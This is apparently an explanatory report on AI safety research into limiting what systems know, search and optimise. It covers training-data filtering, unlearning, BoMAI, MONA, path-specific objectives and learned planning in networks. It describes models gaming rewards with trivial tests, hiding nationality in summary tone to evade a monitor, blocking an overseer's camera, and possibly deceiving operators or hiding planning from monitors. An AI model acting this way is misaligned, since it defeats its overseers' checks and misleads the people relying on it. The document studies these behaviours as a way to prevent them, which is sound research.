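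Filtering didn't stop the models from using information they were given. O'Brien and colleagues used another AI model to help write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when a question came with the abstract containing its answer. An agent with a search engine can therefore look up much of what the developers removed. Similarly, a renewal system with no knowledge of deadlines could find last year's campaign results in the company's records.

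O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could make use of this weakness by running a filtered model on its own servers and connecting it to a database of sensitive knowledge only when a trusted user is asking. The company could then choose how much sensitive knowledge the model can use for each user, which it can't do with knowledge built into the weights.

Filtering training data also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. Other researchers had found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works when the knowledge being removed is precise and comes from a small share of the documents, but that toxicity requires no precise knowledge.

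A filter could remove only some of what a system would learn about people. Few documents mention the grandmaster's affair, or that the compliance officer reads one message in twenty, so a filter could remove those facts. But novels, advertisements and news reports are full of people who hurry to buy because they fear the price will rise, and no filter could remove that pattern without removing most of the text. To produce a system that doesn't know how people react, developers would need different data altogether. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest using a virtual environment generated by a computer program.

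*Deep Ignorance* also tested only models much weaker than leading systems, and only on multiple-choice questions and similar formats. The researchers point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of further training can probably run many thousands. The data may be the greater obstacle, since the developers of the biology dataset reported spending over $200,000 on it, its tests and two similar sets.

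### Removing knowledge after training

Developers often want to remove knowledge from a trained model, a process called unlearning. One unlearning method, circuit breaking, adjusts the model so that dangerous text no longer produces its usual internal activations, which disrupts the model's processing of that text.

In O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary tests, circuit breaking suppressed the forbidden knowledge about as well as filtering did. Unlike filtering, it also made models worse at using dangerous information supplied with the question. But circuit breaking soon lost its effect when the researchers trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. A system that keeps learning while it works might recover the knowledge without anyone intending it.

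Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall. But no model resisted an attack that combined further training on the subject with supplying the relevant text.

The researchers also tried teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and added the results to the training text. This gave no clear improvement over filtering, and the filtered models often scored higher on the forbidden questions afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess answers from patterns in the questions.

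False beliefs carry a further risk in a planner. A system that wrongly believes a dangerous plan would fail will avoid that plan, but the same belief may make another plan look better than it is. Because of the optimizer's curse, a planner tends to choose plans it has overrated.

### What a capable agent has to know

Training a network to act directly, without building a world model into it, doesn't prevent a sufficiently capable agent from having one. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove this in *General agents contain world models* by showing that anyone who can observe how such an agent responds to different goals can reconstruct the probabilities that govern its environment.

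The environment in the theorem is a Markov decision process without rewards. In each state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. The agent has at least two actions, always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a list of up to n sub-goals to reach in order, or a choice between several such lists. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer. The agent has a failure rate δ, meaning it achieves every such goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

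To see how the proof works, suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a door. We tell the agent to pull the lever 100 times, and its first action must commit it to one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. The agent meets its goal only if the outcome it chose occurs, so a capable agent picks the more likely one. We repeat this with different values of k and note where the agent changes its choice. If it switches at about k = 30, the lever must open the door about 30% of the time.

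The reconstructed probability P̂ differs from the true probability P by at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The table gives this limit for an event that happens half the time.

| Longest goal (n) | Error if the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0) | Error if it succeeds at least half as often (δ = 0.5) | Error if it succeeds at least a tenth as often (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
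| 11 | 22 points | 32 points | 71 points |
| 101 | 7 points | 10 points | 22 points |
| 10,001 | 0.7 points | 1 point | 2.2 points |

An agent that can pursue long enough goals must therefore have learned a good deal about its environment, even if it usually fails. An agent that pursues only short goals can know much less. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent only has to reach its goal with its next step, its choices give no information about the size of these probabilities, so it needs no world model of this kind.

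An agent can also remain ignorant of rare events. If an event happens 1% of the time, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the possible error is about 1.5 percentage points, so the agent may act as if the event never happens. That could be helpful if the event is an opportunity to steal computing power, but it would be harmful if the event is a customer having a panic attack.

The formula also shows what lower fidelity costs. If the reconstructed probability is wrong by ε, then

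δ ≥ 1 − 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)ε²)

Suppose customers respond to a kind of message half the time, but the system's choices imply 30%. Then there must be at least one goal of up to 26 steps that the system achieves at most half as often as it could, and at least one of up to 126 steps that it achieves at most a tenth as often as it could. These goals may be strange bets like the one about the lever, so the system might still do well on the tasks people care about.

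Most real agents could not meet the theorem's requirement, because the guarantee is worthless if an agent fails completely on even one goal. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, but the researchers could still reconstruct the environment with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to pursue longer goals.

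The original proof also requires an agent that never acts at random and observes the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. An agent that acts partly at random must still learn about its environment, although the reconstruction is less accurate and the proof needs δ to be below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem states.

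A system can be capable without understanding people. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), a world model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. The theorem concerns the environment in which the agent pursues its goals, so an agent whose goals are all about crystals needs to know about crystals. An office assistant that can achieve many different goals through its colleagues must be able to predict those colleagues. Developers can't remove that knowledge and keep the ability, but they can build systems for a narrower range of goals.

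The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain the information. It doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan. The method might help with safety, since Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers could use it to find out what an agent has learned. That would require a version that works outside small, finite environments.

### Tasks that need little knowledge of people

Withholding knowledge of people from a system reduces its usefulness least when people can check its results without relying on anyone's opinion. A program can verify a formal proof, a laboratory can measure whether a new material is stable, and a simulator can test a circuit. A system trained only on these results receives little information about people, but if people also grade its reasoning, it can learn what the graders like.

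Specialised systems for such work exist. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from biological data, and its GNoME system predicted which crystals would be stable. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in 2025, learned from known crystal structures and generates new ones. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, learned from computer-generated proofs.

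But many of the strongest recent systems for these tasks use general language models. In 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported gold-medal-level scores on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, using general models that wrote proofs in ordinary language. The five models that Yang and colleagues tested on mathematics in 2026 were also general. AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, searches for proofs in a formal language, but a version of Gemini, a general model, translated its training problems into that language.

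Chip design also uses both specialised and general systems. Google has used a specialised system, AlphaChip, to arrange components on its chips. Its AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses Gemini models to write and revise programs, and it found a way to simplify an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. Automated tests score AlphaEvolve's programs, so the score doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. But the Gemini models learned from text by and about people, and they keep that knowledge when they work on chip design.

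## Limiting how far the objective reaches

Designers of systems that work among people can restrict which consequences affect the score without changing the search or the world model. AlphaEvolve's automated tests restrict the score in this way for programs.

### An agent in a sealed room

One way to limit an objective's reach is to end it before the outside world can respond. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). It runs on a computer in a locked room with a human operator, and no information can leave while the door is shut. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, and any steps left in it give no reward. The agent maximises the reward for the current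 episode only.

If the agent persuaded the operator to go out and rent a thousand computers for it, the operator would have entered every reward for that episode before the computers arrived, so the agent would gain nothing. The room makes outside resources arrive too late, however quickly they can be arranged. An ordinary deadline doesn't give this protection, because a software agent may be able to take over a server within a minute.

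A guarantee is harder to prove because the agent has to learn its world model. Two models may have predicted every reward so far equally well, even though the reward is the number the operator types in one and the number stored in a memory cell of the computer in the other. Under the second model, the agent might gain by tricking the operator into having somebody alter that cell later. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalise models that need a lot of memory to work out what happens during an episode. They multiply a model's starting weight by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra memory cell it needs. At β = 0.5, a model that needs ten more cells starts out about 1,000 times less likely.

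"Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence" (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) considers an agent that is sealed in a room and seeks reward only until the door opens. The paper assumes that an accurate model in which outside events affect the reward needs more memory than the true model, which can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. Given this assumption, it proves that the probability that the agent eventually stops using such models approaches 1 as β shrinks, which penalizes memory use more heavily. The evidence for the assumption, that game-playing programs tend to use more memory in larger environments, is only loosely related to it.

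A human mentor sometimes takes over for a whole episode, more often when the agent expects to learn a lot from it. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's share of episodes shrinks towards zero and that the agent's reward becomes at least as high as the mentor's. The proof requires the true environment to be among the models the agent considers, so the agent would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. A later version, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), acknowledges that the design is impractical and gives only informal arguments about the agent's behaviour before it reaches that limit.

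The operator's beliefs are still inside the objective's scope. An agent that proposes a cancer treatment is rewarded for convincing the operator, who can't run a clinical trial in a locked room. Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may deceive the operator, but don't consider this dangerous, because people can adjust the procedure until it works. For example, after discovering that one proposal was faulty, a team could ask the agent in the next episode for the best argument against its new proposal. This assumes that people discover faults before those faults do much harm. The agent has no reason to make a treatment harmful, but it has reason to make it safe only in ways the operator can check.

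### One step at a time, with an overseer's approval

Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied a short horizon to the training of neural networks. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for every reward that follows it, with later rewards discounted by γ:

credit for an action = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, replace this sum with two terms:

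credit for an action = rᴵ + rᴬ

Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval gives each action a reward with two terms. The first, rᴵ, is the immediate reward. The second, rᴬ, is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to.

In the renewal example, plan D starts with a request for the sales team's records. Ordinary reinforcement learning would credit that request with the extra revenue of the following years. Under MONA, the reward for the request depends only on the overseer's judgment of it. If the overseer sees no reason for a messaging system to hold those records, the system has no incentive to ask for them. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that when a MONA agent acts, it has an incentive to influence its current situation, reward and approval, but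 not later ones.

MONA does much less against plan C, the false deadline. If the immediate reward counts this week's renewals, the message still brings in 460 of them in a single step. Farquhar and colleagues call this *single-step reward hacking* and leave it to other methods. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, where two or more actions together earn a reward that none of them would earn alone.

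They tested MONA in three small environments, using the same rewards for MONA and for ordinary training.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. Most of the reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. Another model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model had learned to write trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times, with an already sorted list, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good for training to improve it, and they believe this affected what it explored.

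In the second experiment, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow matched the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality matched it every time. A match earned a reward of 1 and a mismatch earned −1, so a model that relied on cash flow could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher than this and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, the group that the data always rejected. The MONA model scored about 0.4. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary model's score dropped sharply and the MONA model's did not.

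The third environment is a simple grid game called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees the first box go in. An agent can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. Agents that planned further ahead blocked the camera more often, but the MONA agent didn't learn to block it. MONA also removed the behavior from an agent that had already learned it.

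*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent preprint, reports reward hacking rates of 91.5% for ordinary training and 0.0% for MONA. The figures come from data the original team released, so they are weaker evidence than results from new training runs would be.

Each environment contains a trick the researchers had planted or expected, and two of the environments last only two steps. A fourth environment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, gave no clear result. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes tried this, but they settled into ordinary bidding under both kinds of training.

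### Why the overseer must not see the result

Letting the overseer check how an action turned out before approving it can bring back reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan environment by having a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary and using the resulting reward as the approval. The model being trained learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen copy to reject English applicants.

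A stronger predictor can cause the same problem without seeing the result. Suppose the overseer asks a prediction market how well each summary will do. Traders may notice the hidden signal, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will succeed. Better forecasts can therefore lead the overseer to approve more good plans, but also more tricks the overseer doesn't understand.

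If a system has no way to game its reward, ignoring later results would only waste information. For example, a company would normally want its system to learn that customers prefer short reminders. Under MONA, the system can still learn this from immediate rewards, or from an overseer who knows it and approves of short messages, but not from rewards that arrive later.

### The overseer's foresight as a ceiling

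Under MONA, a long plan is only as good as the overseer's judgement of its steps. In the earlier example, spending ten days acquiring computers triples a system's speed, so over 20 days preparing gives 30 units of progress and working directly gives 20. If the overseer believes the computers would make the system only 1.5 times as fast, preparing looks worth 15 units. The overseer therefore approves of working directly, and the project ends with 20 units. Even if the system's world model predicts the tripling perfectly, the system gains nothing by acting on that prediction.

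If the overseer does know about the tripling, its approval leads the system to prepare for it. MONA therefore still allows the system to acquire resources, but only when the overseer thinks doing so is worthwhile.

The ceiling can still be well above what the overseer could do unaided, since judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the value an expert would obtain by continuing from that point, the MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. But some good plans look bad even to experts. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won its second game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of move 37, which top players at first took for a blunder. An overseer would probably have rated the move poorly, and MONA would have trained the program not to play it.

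The Camera Dropbox experiments show how a worse overseer affects the choice of horizon. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent had to plan several steps ahead by itself to do the task well. A longer horizon also made it more likely to block the camera. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon that was long enough for the task but too short for blocking the camera. The safe range grew when blocking the camera took more boxes, but designers of real systems won't know how many steps the shortest trick of this kind takes.

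A developer can set the horizon anywhere between one step and the whole task by counting real rewards for M steps and relying on approval after that. Performance doesn't always rise with M. In a small example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 points and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the short-sighted choice happens to lead to higher rewards later.

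The experiments mostly used approval that the researchers had designed or computed from a known good policy. In practice, developers would have to train a model to give approval. Heath tested learned approval in Camera Dropbox and interprets the results as showing too little optimization and no return of reward hacking. Heath concludes that the main engineering problem is now to build approval models that have enough foresight and don't bring reward hacking back.

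Long projects are harder because somebody has to judge what today's step will be worth years later, for example when a system is helping a company grow over five years. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that approval during training could come from prediction markets or even whole research projects, which would be expensive. In 2025 they did not recommend MONA for existing systems, because they thought the possible harm was still limited and monitoring would catch most of it.

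For many tasks, a system with a short horizon is nearly as useful as one with a longer horizon. Carlsmith thinks that much of what people want from AI systems takes place over fairly short periods, though he gives exceptions such as managing a retirement portfolio. He sees no strong commercial argument for systems that optimise over an unlimited future.

### Judging the steps instead of the result

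MONA develops an older proposal to reward a system for how it works instead of what it achieves. Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for this in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They favoured systems built from steps that people can understand and check, such as finding the relevant papers, extracting their results and weighing them. One of their reasons was that the outcome of a long-range forecast or a policy decision arrives too late to train on, but people can judge the reasoning straight away.

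If the renewal system is scored only on whether staff approve of how it chose its facts, drafted the message and checked the price, a false deadline can't raise its score by increasing renewals. But staff can misjudge a step, so the system still has an incentive to produce steps that look right to them.

Stuhlmüller and Byun thought it was an open question whether the most powerful systems would learn mainly from process or from outcomes. Training on outcomes is simpler, because nobody has to break the task into steps, and it can produce methods that no reviewer would have suggested. But some evidence suggests it teaches worse reasoning. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained language models on school mathematics problems. Models trained only on final answers got about as many answers right as models given feedback on each step, but models needed feedback on steps, or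 a reward model that imitated it, to get the reasoning right.

In the loan experiment, the ordinary model was also penalised for a bad summary, but reward from the final decision flowed back to the summary step and taught the model to hide nationality in the summary's tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that training of this kind favours processes that both look good and lead to a high final reward. Feedback on steps removes the incentive for a multi-step trick only if later results can't add to the reward for earlier steps.

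In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the model still hid them. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to encode information in its tone, but weaker evidence that the monitor's penalty drove it to do so.

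The size of a step also matters, because a system can hide a trick within one step, such as writing a program that only stores the test answers. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. For a very capable system, the steps might have to be very short, though nobody knows how short.

### Letting the system predict beliefs without profiting from them

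A designer may want to keep a long horizon and remove only one way of raising the score. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for *delicate* parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, that are hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Nothing limits how accurately the system may predict them, but its score counts only the effects of its actions that don't pass through them.

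Let a be the plan under consideration, ā a default plan, and Z the delicate part of the world. The ordinary score is U(a, Z_a), where Z_a is what Z becomes under plan a. The path-specific score is

U(a, Z_ā)

The objective scores plan a by its predicted result if the delicate part, Z, took the value Z_ā that it would have under the default ā. Because Z_ā doesn't depend on a, the system can't raise its score by changing Z.

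In the renewal example, let Z be customers' beliefs about the price, and let the default be the plain reminder. As before, 70% of customers who expect a price rise renew, and 30% of the others do. Plan B is an exception because it persuades a few more to renew by listing the features they use. Plan E sends the technically true message that today's price isn't promised after tonight. It gets 400 renewals, which implies that 250 customers expect a rise.

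| Plan | Customers who come to expect a price rise | Predicted renewals | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Plain reminder | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| B. Reminder listing useful features | 0 | 340 | 340 |
| C. False deadline | 400 | 460 | 300 |
| E. "We can't promise today's price after tonight" | 250 | 400 | 300 |

The system sends plan B. Its world model still predicts that the false deadline would bring 460 renewals, but 160 of those depend on a belief that the path-specific score leaves out. The score also treats plan E like plan C, although a penalty on false statements would let plan E through.

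The system can still respond to beliefs it didn't cause. If a newspaper article has already convinced 100 customers that the price will rise, the default includes them, and the forecast for the plain reminder becomes 340. The system can plan for the extra renewals, but it gains nothing by convincing anyone else.

Designers can choose the default in three ways. They can predict what would happen under a policy they trust, such as the reminders that staff used to send. They can use a rule for how beliefs usually change, such as a few customers each week coming to expect a rise. Or they can keep beliefs fixed as they were before the message. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt consider the first option the most principled, but it requires a simulation of the whole system.

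The boundary of Z is hard to draw because every message works by changing something in the reader's mind. If the designers included all of a customer's beliefs, plan B would also fall to 300, and the system would have no basis for choosing between messages. If they include only beliefs about the price, the system can lie about something else. Suppose a plan F tells customers that their saved files will disappear tonight, and 350 believe it and renew at the same 70% rate. Plan F then scores 440 and wins. The list of things to protect therefore has the same coverage problem.

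The score also gives no credit for correcting a false belief. If the price really were about to double, a warning would help customers, but the system would gain nothing by sending it.

The score also does not discourage harmful side effects. Suppose plan G lists the useful features slightly better than plan B, but its wording also happens to make 250 customers expect a price rise. If the better list alone would bring 345 renewals, G scores 345 and wins. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. They have no general way to prove stability.

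Protecting an overseer's beliefs has another drawback. In the earlier example, the compliance officer's threat to stop the campaign made plan C less attractive. If the designers add the officer's opinion to Z, the system no longer gains by fooling the officer. But its score is then calculated as if the officer were reacting to the plain reminder, so the officer's objections to a different message no longer lower it. The company would still need the officer to block bad messages after the system has chosen them.

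Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on two simulated problems. In the first, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person blocks the short path beside a river. Taking the long way earns 1 point, while pushing the person into the river and taking the short way earns 10, so the ordinary agent pushes. The path-specific agent goes the long way, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person has fallen in for some other reason, it takes the short way.

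The second problem was a simulated news site on which readers become more interested in whatever topics the system shows them. The researchers treated readers' preferences as delicate and their loyalty to the site as fair to influence. All three kinds of default slowed the drift in preferences with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. But preferences still drifted, even when the system chose topics at random. The delicate part isn't stable here, and removing the incentive to influence it reduced the drift without stopping it.

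The approach also needs a very good world model. A company can count how many customers renewed after a message, but it can't tell from that count how many renewed because of a false belief. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt note that for tasks with more than one step, experiments alone generally can't separate the two paths, so designers need further assumptions or a simulator. A developer who limits the world model for safety would therefore make this kind of objective harder to use.

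### Prediction without a preferred outcome

A still narrower objective would give a system no preference about what happens in the world. Yoshua Bengio and co-authors propose such a system, which they call Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. The system would keep considering several theories when the data don't settle which is right. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, later that year to develop the idea.

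The score depends on how well the theories and answers fit the evidence. When asked what would happen if the company sent the false deadline, such a system should answer that 460 customers would renew and that 400 would be misled. Neither outcome raises its score, so a person decides whether to send it. Bengio and co-authors also suggest using the system as a guardrail. Before another AI system acts, the predictor estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and software blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

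A system meant only to predict accurately can still have an incentive to influence events if its forecasts affect what they predict. Suppose managers ask whether they will close a product line this year (the numbers are invented). If the forecast is 95%, staff leave and the line closes with a probability of 95%. If the forecast is 40%, people carry on and the probability is 40%. Both forecasts are correct once announced. Forecasts are often scored by their squared error, which averages p(1 − p) for a correct forecast p, or about 0.05 for the first forecast and 0.24 for the second. A system that chose its answers for their eventual accuracy would therefore announce 95% and probably cause the closure.

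One remedy is to ask the system for the probability of an event in an imagined world where nobody reads its answer. The forecast can't influence the event in that world, so the system can't gain by steering events. The drawback is that managers receive a forecast for a world slightly different from their own, and the difference is largest when their reaction to the forecast would most affect the outcome.

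A predictor is also less useful than an agent for work that requires many decisions, because somebody has to ask the questions, choose a plan and carry it out. Its honest answers can still do damage when people ask for the plan most likely to work and then follow it, as in the dialogue about curing cancer.

### Whether training produces the intended objective

In BoMAI, the objective is part of the program. The agent computes which actions maximise the reward for the episode, so nothing beyond the episode can affect its choice as long as its world model is right. MONA and process supervision only limit what training rewards, and the trained network may pursue something else.

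Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed one key for each. During training there were more boxes than keys, so collecting keys was always useful. In testing there were more keys than boxes, and the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use. Its learned goal reached further than the reward. Ngo and colleagues point out that a better world model can make such a failure worse.

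A system's time horizon could also end up longer than its designers intended. Carlsmith gives the example of a system that learns to be harmless in a sense that includes preventing harm in the distant future.

As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, MONA removes the reward for multi-step tricks but doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them. If developers train a model to have a stable character, that character might include aims that lead to such tricks. Short-sighted training also doesn't always produce short-sighted behaviour. Developers train language models to predict one token at a time, yet the models write coherent paragraphs.

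Training a network only to predict text may not prevent it from developing goals either. Ngo and colleagues leave the question open, since much of that text comes from people pursuing goals. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on a training method that produces only a predictor, which ordinary language model training may not do.

The MONA experiments are somewhat reassuring because training shifted the models' behavior in the intended direction. But those models had little chance to show a long-term goal of their own because their tasks ended after two steps or, in the grid game, after at most 50 steps.

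### What each kind of limit gives up

The renewal model allows a rough comparison with limits on search and prediction. The first column of figures shows how many renewals the best honest message would bring.

| Limit | Renewals from the best honest message | Chance of sending a deceptive message |
|---|---|---|
| None, with 100,000 candidates | 475 | 99% |
| Only 10 candidates | 362 | 0.9% |
| World model at a third of full fidelity, 100,000 candidates | 475 | about 5% |
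| Score ignores customers' reaction to false deadlines, 100,000 candidates | 475 | 0.1% |

The last and third rows are both too favourable. The last row looks best because the system can still search widely for honest messages, but that result depends on the designers picking out exactly the reaction to exclude, and plan F shows how a system can find another reaction. The third row leaves out the harm that poor prediction does to honest messages.

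The three limits also reduce performance in different ways. A cap on search makes the system slightly worse at every task. Withholding knowledge of people makes it much worse at office work but only slightly worse at formal mathematics. Relying on an overseer's approval reduces performance only slightly where the overseer understands the task, but the loss grows as the system gets better than the overseer at predicting consequences.

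The performance lost when MONA rules out good plans is hard to measure. A developer could train one system with MONA and another without it, then compare their scores. In Go, a higher score for the system trained without MONA would show that MONA had ruled out some good moves, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the score is only a proxy, the same gap could come from good plans that the overseer would have rejected or from tricks that the overseer can't see.

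## Whether a limit holds when the missing part is added back

Engineers who write a planning loop by hand can reduce the number of candidate plans, replace the world model or change the objective without touching the other parts. A trained neural network has no labelled parts to adjust. It may compare several answers internally before producing one, and its users can make up for what it lacks with a short program or their own judgement.

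### Planning that nobody built in

In *model-free* reinforcement learning, a system learns which actions to take without a separate part that predicts their results. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo predicted that a very capable system trained this way would end up planning with an implicit world model anyway. He also predicted that if engineers did build in a world model, they would learn very little from the system's design about how it thinks.

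The clearest test of the first prediction uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) describes networks that learned the game through model-free training and did better with extra time to compute. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a plan inside such a network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute.

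Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out how the network makes its plan. It stores the plan in 59 grids, each with one number for every square of the puzzle. In the simplest grids, a high number on a square means that a box there will move in that grid's direction. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, so another path can take its place.

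When the researchers erased what these 59 grids had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 grids lowered it by only 10.5%. Four more networks, each trained separately, worked the same way. These results strongly support Ngo's first prediction, though they come from a tiny world where planning is almost the only way to succeed.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

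The leading chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network that suggests moves with a hand-written tree search. Jenner and colleagues showed in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) that in some positions the network looks ahead by itself. They ran the network on a slightly changed board, for example with a piece removed, and copied its activations for one square at a time into a run on the original board. Copying the activations for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move. A simple classifier could also predict the third move in the sequence from the activations.

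Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that a chess network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. The network also seems to consider several lines of play, though this varies widely between positions.

Leela is a weaker test of Ngo's first prediction than the Sokoban network, because Leela was trained to copy the choices of a tree search. It fits his second prediction better, because its network is meant to suggest moves but also does some of the searching.

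*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) reports that the engine's network still earned ratings of about 2,100 to 2,300 on the chess website Lichess with the tree search switched off. Limiting this engine to one candidate move would therefore leave it a strong player. It is unclear how much of that strength comes from looking ahead rather than recognising patterns.

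### Look-ahead in language models

Language models write one token at a time but might still choose later words in advance. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *What's the plan?* (2026) concludes that implicit planning is universal and already present in models with 1 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, apply a stricter test, under which a model plans only if something inside it both causes a later word and shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model that is going to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "accountant" has to write "an" first. They don't count a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on as planning, even though anyone can predict its later outputs.

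Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was correct. Strengthening the internal features for the planned word fivefold made models that had wrongly written "a" much more likely to write "an". The middle-sized models therefore had some of the machinery for planning but didn't use it reliably.

Planning a rhyme requires looking further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen describe earlier work in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, selected "rabbit" in advance to rhyme with "grab it" and wrote the second line of a couplet to lead up to it. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom wrote the line to lead up to it.

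Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show why finding information about a later word doesn't prove planning. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line. They then replaced those activations with ones from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the second lines switched to the new rhyme, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems. The replacement had almost no effect in the other models, which had up to 70 billion parameters. These models relied on the rhyming word itself throughout.

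Over longer passages, models seem to look ahead only a short distance. *ParaScopes* (2025) found that a small Llama model's activations held about as much information about the coming paragraph as seeing its first 5 to 10 tokens would give. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that signs of planning weakened sharply with distance.

Written reasoning shows a similar pattern. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its activations as it reasoned. In one task, the model counted how often a digit appeared in a list and said whether the total was odd or even. The classifiers did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, after which they were right more than 90% of the time. On easier tasks, early activations gave a rough hint of the answer.

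If this holds more generally, plans with many steps mostly have to pass through the written reasoning, where a monitor can read them. Developers could change that by training a model to work several steps ahead in its activations before it writes anything. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes a way to do this, which improved results on Sudoku and similar puzzles. The method takes a lot of compute, but it would move some of the search out of the written reasoning, so the monitor could not read it.

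### Whether the parts can be told apart

In the Sokoban network, the same mechanism proposes moves, predicts their results and scores them. The weights that extend a path by one square also encode where a push will move a box. The numbers along a path act as its score, because when two paths conflict, the network usually picks the one with the higher numbers.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that this learned score differs from the reward used in training. Training deducted 0.1 points per step, but the numbers along a path don't fall as the path gets longer. The network tends to take short paths because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths, so changing how this network searches can also change which outcomes it pursues.

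A small change can also make the network plan further ahead. The researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level.

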